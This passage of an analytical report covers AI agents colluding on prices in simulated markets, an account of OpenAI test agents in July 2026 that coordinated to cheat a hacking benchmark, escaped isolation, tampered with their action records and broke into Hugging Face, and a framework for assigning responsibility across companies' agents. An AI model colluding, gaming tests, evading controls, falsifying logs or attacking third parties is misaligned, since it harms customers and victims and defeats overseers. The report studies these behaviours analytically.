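undercutting: 18 + 6*d* + 6*d*² + … = 18 + 6*d* / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the price high is at least as good if

*d* ≥ (18 − 10) / (18 − 6) ≈ 0.67.

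At *d* = 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 72. At *d* = 0.5, keeping it high is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 24, so the firm undercuts.

Pricing software matters here because it reacts quickly. If the rival needed two periods to respond, the undercutter would earn 18 twice, and the threshold would rise to about 0.82. A program that checks its rival's prices every hour leaves the rival almost no time to profit from a cut.

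The formula gives the condition under which high prices can last. Low prices can last too, because a firm that expects its rival to charge a low price gains nothing by raising its own price alone. To charge the high price, the firms need a way to reach it together. Managers could do this by talking to each other, which is illegal, and pricing programs might do it by trial and error. Economists call the programs' result tacit collusion if the firms never agree to it.

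### Learning programs and German petrol stations

Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested this in 2020 with Q-learning, an older form of AI. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price, given the prices that it and its rival charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the result. It can therefore learn to respond to a rival's price cut with a cut of its own.

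The simulated market had two firms whose products differed slightly and cost 1 each to make. Competing firms would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. The programs could not communicate, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish price cuts and then return gradually to the high price, much as players do in the repeated game.

The best-known evidence from a real market is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is hard to explain if the software merely matched prices to demand better, because a single adopter should then have gained too. However, the stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in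 how the stations set prices.

The petrol study also cannot establish that the programs learned to punish each other, because their speed alone might explain the higher prices. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when some have faster pricing technology than others. A slow firm has little reason to cut its price if a faster one will match the cut almost immediately.

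### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models do not need to learn pricing from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market. In each of 300 periods, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It also wrote plans and insights for its next turn. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation, nor did they tell either agent that its competitor was a computer program.

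Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. In the first, they told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded it that charging less than its competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded what a monopolist would charge. With the second, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

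The reminder gave the model no new information. When asked whether a lower price would sell more, agents with the first version answered yes all 20 times. A small change of emphasis changed what customers paid, so a shopkeeper could raise prices this way without meaning to.

To find out why, the team searched the agents' plans and found more concern about price wars under the first version. They then rewound runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 such tests, prices were 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The method also erased the agents' insights, which could itself have affected prices, but the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, which suggests that their content mattered.

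The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. Under the first version, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its price by an average of only about 1 cent in the next period. The estimates imply that if the first agent kept its price down permanently, the other would eventually cut its price by only about 2 cents. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than this average suggests. Still, fear of a price war seems to explain the high prices better than punishment does.

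A newer model behaved similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, again well above the competitive price of 1.47. Profits rose by less, on average about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studied a more competitive market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Standard learning programs usually end up competing there, but language-model agents could keep prices high under some instructions and against some competitors.

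### Markets with four different models

Real competitors may well buy their software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets with four sellers, using small, cheap models with little or no reasoning: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. In this market, competing firms would charge 1.33 and a monopolist would charge 2.05.

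The table shows the share of the extra profit from monopoly that the sellers captured. At 0% they earned what competing firms would, and at 100% they earned what a monopolist would. A run counts as stable if prices hardly changed in its last 50 periods.

| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Extra profit captured | Stable runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
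| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

In the GPT result, prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. Even a successful cartel destroys some surplus, because in this market 23.7% of customers buy nothing at the monopoly price, compared with 1.7% at the competitive price.

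Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Prices then fell quickly, and in most markets without GPT they stopped moving. But in four of the Gemini-only runs, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, and each earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. The agents had stopped looking for a better price and were not making cartel profits.

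The high prices also had little protection against undercutting. If one seller cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs the same, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 per period. In the repeated game, the threat of retaliation would deter such a cut. But after period 30, Claude agents lowered their prices after a new undercut only 18% of the time, and Gemini agents 22%. Many of these undercuts were only a cent or two, so larger ones might have provoked more retaliation. The high prices seem to have lasted partly because hardly any agent tried a large cut.

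In the mixed markets, Gemini agents did most to keep prices high, but DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's competitors charged a little less and took more of the customers. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the two GPT-4 agents different instructions. The agent with the reminder about lower prices charged less and earned more. A company that understood this would prefer its agent to follow a competitor's high price rather than set one.

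### Competing vending machines

The agents in those markets could communicate only through prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, lets agents email each other in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which each agent runs a vending machine at the same location. In a test reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran machines on a busy San Francisco street. The agents knew that the others were AI agents, but not which models they ran on.

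GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50 to buy. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus, according to Inc. Russia, but management never intervened.

The repeated game shows why this agreement was so fragile. Suppose the location sells 30 bottles a day. At $2.15, each agent sells ten and earns $6.50. An agent that charges $2.14 sells all 30 and earns $19.20 that day. If the others only match that price from then on, each agent earns $6.40 a day, so the undercutter gives up 10 cents a day for a one-time gain of $12.70. Matching would deter undercutting only if *d* were above 0.99. If the others instead cut their prices to cost and nobody earned anything,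 the threshold would be 0.66.

Opus 5 proposed or joined a price agreement in all six arena runs. It also broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It offered competitors wholesale goods at a discount if they kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. This behaviour is much closer to that of an ordinary cartel than anything in the price-only experiments.

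Results have varied between model releases. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed cartels less often than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in September 2026 those three models did not collude with each other, although all three deceived their suppliers.

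The September result covers only four games. If these models colluded in a quarter of all games, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no collusion in four games. The models in the August test also knew they were in a simulation, and might have treated price-fixing as part of a game. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replied that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown this for current models.

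### The case for doubt

Sceptics first objected that the programs learn too slowly, since Calvano's typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods. At one price change a day, even 100,000 periods would take more than 270 years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but only if it could simulate its rivals well. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices without any such training, which answers this objection. Some airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have begun to use generative AI for pricing, though there is no evidence here that they collude.

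A related objection is that programs can appear to collude when they simply have not experimented enough. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, and separately Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, made this point about Q-learning. Lee's results suggest it applies to some language models too. Customers pay the high price either way, but the explanation affects how long that price is likely to last. A competitor that experiments with undercutting could end the high price if the other agents have stopped experimenting, but agents that punish price cuts would retaliate.

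The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones, with two to four sellers, one product per seller and no new competitors. Fish and colleagues found that their results held when demand varied randomly and when the two products differed, but they acknowledge that their market leaves out many real complications. Agents in real markets may also have ways to communicate, which would probably make collusion easier.

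*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) makes the most detailed case that the effect depends on how patient the agents are, how many there are, and what kind of program they face. Two patient language-model agents raised prices by 22%, but agents told to care mainly about immediate profit competed. With three agents, prices could go even higher, though coordination took longer. With four, prices fell and coordination became less stable. A language model facing a Q-learning program did not keep prices high, because the program could not interpret the language model's signals.

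Other experiments make this less reassuring. Lee's four Claude agents captured most of the monopoly profit. None of Lee's seven mixtures of language models from different companies differed significantly from the corresponding single-model markets after correction for testing seven at once. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents with the lower-price reminder that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69. The fragility study may have found a different result because it gave its agents a specific weight for future profit, while Fish and colleagues' instruction was vague.

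The last objection is that better pricing can look like collusion. Software that responds quickly to demand should raise many landlords' rents at once in a boom, even if they never share data. In a working paper on US apartment buildings, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found some support for this. Rents in buildings with pricing software rose more in booms and fell more in busts. But they also found signs of coordination among these landlords, so efficient pricing and collusion may occur together. A rise in rents after landlords adopt the software is therefore weak evidence of collusion by itself. It is more informative to compare what happens when one competitor adopts it with what happens when several do, as the petrol study did.

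### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A firm that charges a high price on its own, expecting its rivals to do the same, does not break this rule, even if customers pay what a cartel would charge.

One reason is that firms often raise prices at the same time for innocent reasons, such as rising costs. Another is that a court would struggle to write an order against tacit collusion. Although it can order competitors to stop exchanging plans, it could hardly order a petrol station to ignore the prices a rival displays across the road. To order a lower price, it would have to decide what the right price is.

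Rivals that share a pricing supplier leave evidence that lawyers can use, such as contracts, data transfers and features that align prices, but rivals that use separate programs may leave none. The economist Timo Klein has warned that a business might not know what strategy its algorithm has learned. Asking the model may not help, since Fish and colleagues received an assurance from GPT-4 that it would not help a seller collude. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department warned companies in 2026 that "the model did it" does not count as compliance, but a prosecutor would still have to find an agreement.

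California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, which was largely illegal already. It also bans coercing someone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends, so a supplier that pressures its customers can break the law even if the customers never agreed with one another. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint must make an agreement plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Renters rarely have such facts before they can demand a company's records.

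New York's law, enacted in October 2025, goes further but covers only rental housing. It targets software that collects data from several landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly uses such recommendations to set rents can break the law without contacting a competitor. The law applies whether or not the data are confidential, whereas the federal RealPage settlement mainly restricts non-public data.

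These rules cover rivals that share a software supplier much better than rivals that run separate programs. If two shops' agents each watch public prices and learn not to undercut each other, New York's law does not apply. AB 325 might apply if both shops use the same product, but someone would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

Telling the agents not to collude is unlikely to be enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate companies that chose how much to sell instead of what price to charge. According to Lee's summary, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism outside the agents did. Regulators would also have to decide whom to penalise, because in Lee's mixed markets the sellers that kept prices high earned less than some of the sellers that followed them.

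## Agents that organised without instruction: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated on a project that nobody had given them. OpenAI had set each one a separate task and intended it to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In the process, agents got around the controls that isolated them and tampered with some of the records of their own actions.

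In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the group worked, using its messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also names the internal model as the main driver.

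### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not lead to the text. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and noticed traces of other agents on a service that supplied software to all of them.

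Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas where others could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the group had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues set aside the files and sorted the messages they could by type. More than half of the sorted messages shared information or ideas, about a quarter asked for something, and only about 5% made plans, assigned work or told others to wait.

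Within hours the agents could produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each answer and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up that check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. The agents were copies of much the same model and made a correlated error, which their messages to each other spread instead of correcting.

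The attack grew out of this work because agents hoped to find details of the scorer on Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files were about the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The 90% figure comes from agents on the board, a small minority of the at least tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and these had already chosen to collaborate against the rules. It therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would attack a company if they had the chance. The agents on the board also influenced each other. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued partly because its peers were doing it, much as agents in an information cascade follow those before them.

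### How the agents divided the work

One agent came to act partly as an orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it. The agent that started the board was running short of its computing budget. About ten hours after its first message, another agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent decided to delegate work and gave out hundreds of assignments.

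While it was active, the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were directing the attack. Its influence extended beyond the agents it assigned directly, because agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

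Other agents took on narrower roles, such as owning a project, maintaining a shared tool or recruiting volunteers for risky trials. During the attack, several agents assigned others to separate parts of it. The eleven most important attack coordinators had all stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine, so the fall in activity doesn't prove that the group depended on the coordinators.

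### Rules for shared resources

The agents shared files, stolen credentials and computers they had broken into, and one agent's change could ruin another's work. They developed rules to prevent this. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, ask others to hold off, or announce a plan and give the others time to veto it.

In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked for a precedent and found that a third agent had once waited and then stepped in. The agent with the copy then announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

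The rules often worked less well. One agent proposed a riskier action, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another asked for others to hold off on shared work, but someone overwrote it anyway. The successor complained of too much duplicated effort. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that in communities that manage fisheries or pastures well over long periods, members usually monitor each other and penalise those who break the rules. Wijk and colleagues describe no penalties for agents that ignored the rules.

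Identity was also a problem because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody wanted. Agents then began digitally signing important messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Useful customs spread by imitation, as names did in the naming game. The list of messages had become very long, so one agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and asked its peers to reply to its mailbox. Other agents then copied the idea. This is less surprising than the spread of a name in the naming game, where any letter would have worked equally well, because a mailbox saved effort.

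### Risky trials as a public good

A public good is something one user can benefit from without leaving less for others, and that its supplier can't easily withhold from anyone. Information on a shared message board fits this description well. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to supply too little of such goods, because each member benefits whether or not it contributes.

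The group often got its most useful information from trials that could end the run of the agent that tried them. For example, an agent could arrange for details about the scoring to reach the board after it had submitted its work. The agent risked failing its task and gained nothing even if the trial worked, because its run was over by the time the information arrived.

Suppose a trial has a probability *q* of producing useful information, which would raise the chance of passing for each of *n* other agents by *g*. The volunteer gives up its own chance of passing, *p*. If *a* is the weight it gives to another agent's success compared with its own, it should volunteer when

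*a* × *q* × *n* × *g* > *p*.

With *q* = 0.10, *n* = 300 and *g* = 0.05, a trial produces an average of 1.5 extra passes for the others.

| Volunteer | Own chance of passing | Net gain to the group | Weight on others needed to volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has plenty of budget left | 40% | 1.10 passes | 0.27 |
| Has little budget left | 5% | 1.45 passes | 0.033 |
| Expects to be disqualified anyway | 1% | 1.49 passes | 0.007 |

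The group gains in every row, but a purely selfish agent (*a* = 0) would never volunteer. An agent with little to lose needs to care only slightly about its peers to volunteer. With 3 other agents instead of 300, the expected benefit would be only 0.015 passes, so even an agent that valued the others as much as itself should refuse to give up a 5% chance of passing. Olson's large groups fail because their members are selfish, but if each member cares a little about every other, a larger group can make volunteering easier.

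Recruiters on the board used much the same reasoning. The successor told long-running agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to run risky trials. Recruiters also approached agents that had already seen the answer to their task and so expected the scorer to disqualify them. One such agent had promised to run a trial but tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent appears to have agreed, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the trial.

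The agent that first proposed sending back details of the scoring eventually decided not to run a trial itself, because it judged that the group already had good evidence and that the risk to its task was too high. In the formula, *g* had fallen but *p* had not.

When several agents volunteer to find out the same thing, all but one waste their runs. On the evening of 9 July, several agents that were running the same risky experiment on themselves stopped posting, and another agent warned everyone to stop. Seven agents had ended their runs within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period for many hours, though the investigators did not confirm that the experiment was the cause. Failures could also be useful, as when a volunteer in a different trial never reported back and others told the group not to repeat it.

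Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, although agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks. Agents rarely made explicit trades, in which one helped another in return for the same favour. The volunteers may not have been altruistic. Some wrote about helping their peers, but one wrote that it should obey the collective. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in approved settings, and these agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

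Agents needed less generosity to join the attack than to volunteer for a risky trial. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. Nobody checked these labels carefully, but they suggest that most of the agents expected to benefit from joining.

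The published accounts differ over the agents' main aim. OpenAI's technical report describes them as searching for solutions to the test. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's post-mortem, also describes agents looking for answers. It quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Their classifier labelled this as the primary motive of about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or earlier attempts as that of about 30%.

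The difference affects how well the public-good explanation fits, because a solution to one task helps only the agents with that task, whereas a way to fool the scorer would help all of them. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' messages and reasoning, so their account of the motive is probably the better one, but many agents aimed for both.

### Results that one agent could not have reached

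Some of the group's results were impossible for a lone agent. Each agent stopped running when it submitted its work, so it could not learn what happened afterwards. On 11 July, a recruit with technical help from several others sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Its own run had ended, but later agents used the information to plan further trials. A lone agent also could not use the result of any trial that destroyed its chance of continuing, because it would have nobody to pass the result to.

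The board also kept information for longer than any single agent could. Agents ran out of budget, and some lost recent work when the system reset them, but their messages remained on the board. The founder's notes saved its successor from repeating others' work.

It is harder to say whether the attack needed a group. One agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials and, the next day, discovered the first way into the company's systems. Hundreds of agents then joined in, and a different one made the next major advance later that day. Yet OpenAI attributes the main confirmed chain of the intrusion to a single instance of its internal model. A capable agent with enough time might have done much of the damage alone, with the group making the attack faster and broader. Nobody has run the same test with one agent, so the effect of the agents' interaction is unknown.

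By the end of the period under investigation, the agents had found no general way to fool the check they imagined, so the project had failed by their own standard. They produced a lot of new information, but most of it concerned a problem that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### The agents that refused

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One recognised malicious activity and decided to stay out of it. Another gained the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it, but kept exploring with stolen credentials.

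In one case, an agent dropped a whole plan because another agent objected. It wanted to email a researcher from a computer the group had broken into, to ask for access to private data, and it first asked the board for consent. The other agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to gain access. That agent had itself found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, so it objected to manipulating a person despite having helped with the break-in.

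No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as the proper authority.

A single agent's report might have stopped everyone, while its refusal to join would have removed only one participant out of hundreds. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1-in-400 chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would have been about 95%. But copies of one model don't decide independently, so a company can't count on a large group to include a whistleblower. OpenAI might have been more likely to get a warning if it had given every agent an obvious way to report a problem.

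### What each party contributed

ExploitGym's developers unintentionally contributed the impossible tasks. They estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is partly because agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

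A misunderstanding about scoring contributed to the attack. The paper on the benchmark led agents to expect a check that OpenAI did not use. Without that belief, they would probably have had much less reason to search Hugging Face and would have submitted the answers they already had. They would still have cheated, but the harm would probably have been limited to a misleading test result.

OpenAI ran the shared software service through which the agents found each other. It had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software cut attempts to break into other systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. This suggests that the test conditions strongly affected the agents' behaviour, although OpenAI was judging its own safeguards.

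OpenAI also had warnings. Agents had used improvised message boards during training in May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a similar board in an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the shared service. It rebuilt the service, which erased the old board, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents created a new board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

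People outside OpenAI also made the attack easier. Fourteen working Hugging Face credentials were in a public data set, and Hugging Face's own systems had flaws that the agents exploited. Agents entered parts of the company's production systems, read some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code, and the company had to investigate and repair the damage. This harm was an externality of the test, because Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run it. Agents also misused resources belonging to customers of two other services.

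Several of these contributions may have been necessary for the attack, so each of those parties could count as a cause under the counterfactual test. But their choices were very different. Accidentally publishing a password is an ordinary mistake, while OpenAI was running powerful hacking agents and had already seen them break out of their limits.

### How far the evidence goes

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They first received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which together covered only around 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. They asked for a more complete set and received it on the third visit. To check how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random and found the likely author of all but one among their transcripts. Some of their main findings, including that the agents had successfully falsified parts of their records,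 came only from this last visit.

There was too much material for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators searched it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was examining, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately deceived them. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the labels for agents' motives. Even without these problems, an agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it made a decision.

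The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's explanation is that the models learned to collaborate through an approved tool and then applied the habit elsewhere. The company found that some agents had used improvised channels during training and that the training had reinforced this. In one training run, the more serious cases rose sharply. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI reports no experiment testing whether the behaviour disappears without the collaboration training. The outside investigators could not run one because they had no access to the internal model.

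OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

Critics argued that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that a company should not be able to edit an independent report about itself. They also objected that the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to examine future incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on good relations with AI companies, and say that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and point out that OpenAI shared a great deal of data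 and invited them back twice.

Their answer is candid, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The terms cast more doubt on what the report leaves out than on what it includes, since much of its content is embarrassing to OpenAI. A fuller investigation would also need experiments. For example, investigators could give another model the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment, with and without a message board, and measure how often agents try to break out. That would separate the effect of the group from the effect of the tasks, which investigators can't do from the records of a single incident.

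## Who answers when several companies' agents cause a result

OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so investigators could get most of the records from one company. If the agents belong to three companies, each company holds only part of the record, controls only its own agent and can blame the other two. Who answers for the result then depends heavily on the rules the companies agreed on beforehand, and on the law that applies if they agreed on none.

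### Three levels of common governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. They wrote their framework at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and published it on 10 August 2026. The framework does not commit the government to any course of action.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations each govern their own agents but accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or take from a platform. Open environments have no common authority, and any order comes from standards that participants choose to adopt.

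Besides attribution, the framework covers three practices across these levels. Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts within a mandate from its principal. Oversight means that people can follow what agents do and intervene. Evaluation means testing whether the system is fit for purpose. The table gives a typical problem for each.

| Practice | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
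|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The record is scattered over many agents' logs | Each company holds only its own part of the record | An agent may have no identity that anyone can verify |
| Authorisation | An agent obeys another agent that had no right to ask | A company cannot reverse a deal alone | Nobody can force a runaway agent to shut down |
| Oversight | Agents do more than people can review | No company sees the pattern across all of them | Agents' messages may drift into formats people cannot read |
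| Evaluation | Agents that pass tests separately can fail together | No company can fully test the others' agents | Counterparties are unknown and keep changing |

A company's level depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. The level can change without the company noticing. For example, a help desk built for human customers is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends an agent instead.

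Much of the framework addresses problems that few companies have yet. Reid and colleagues found that deliberately connected agents were rare in mid-2026, and they had not seen any organisation connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Customer-facing agents typically passed on the whole query, and often only one agent was active at a time. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but humans currently negotiate for the suppliers. Some of the infrastructure is arriving, however. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, makes a purchase.

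### One purchase at each level

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent buys server hardware. This section extends the example by adding a carrier and a fire. The buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers and backup batteries. A supplier's sales agent negotiates the order over several days, and a carrier's agent books the transport. Partway through the negotiation, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit, but its agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to pay $18,000.

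The purchasing agent also asks for batteries that are "ready". The supplier's agent takes this to mean fully charged, and the carrier's agent takes it to mean packed for ordinary freight. A battery catches fire in the carrier's depot, and the fire does $100,000 of damage to the shop next door.

A large company that owned all three agents could prevent the overspending by making the purchasing agent recheck its limit before every commitment. It could also replace free text with a form that has separate fields for charge level and hazard class, and test the three agents together before using them. Finding the cause of the fire would be harder, even though every message would be on the company's own systems. Each agent's reading of "ready" was reasonable, so there may be no decisive mistake. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and conclude that such a result can only be attributed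 to the participating agents together. They suggest deciding in advance which person is accountable for each agent or process.

An operator with authority over every agent can at least stop one that keeps causing trouble. In mid-2025, several agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Sage eventually banned o3 after months of similar fabrications, but a company whose supplier's agent causes such problems can't ban it from the supplier's own systems.

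Suppose the three companies meet on a marketplace with common rules. The buyer's log contains the word "ready", and the supplier's log may show how its agent interpreted that word, but someone has to combine the two logs. The marketplace could require verifiable identities, signed records and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature proves that a company stands by its record, but the record could still be false. Competing suppliers would also have to keep sensitive prices out of the shared log, or they could recreate the antitrust problem of shared pricing software.

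The $18,000 deal is more serious here because the buyer can't cancel it alone. The marketplace could make both agents restate the terms before committing, and then allow a cooling-off period. A standard order form would not be enough to prevent the fire, because two companies can mean different things by the same field, so the agreement has to define the terms. Joint tests might reveal the misunderstanding. A test against an imitation supplier built by the buyer would be less likely to reveal it, because the imitation would probably use "ready" in the same sense as the buyer.

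In an open environment, the buyer's agent might find the supplier's agent in a public directory. The supplier's agent could disappear after the sale and return under another name. Its good reputation might come from dozens of identities that all belong to one party. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people. The buyer might therefore have nobody to sue, even if it knows exactly what happened.

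Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every counterparty in an open environment as untrusted. The buyer could cap its agent's spending, limit the agent to narrow tasks or stay out of such environments. Technical standards for proving an agent's identity already exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing free certificates automatically.

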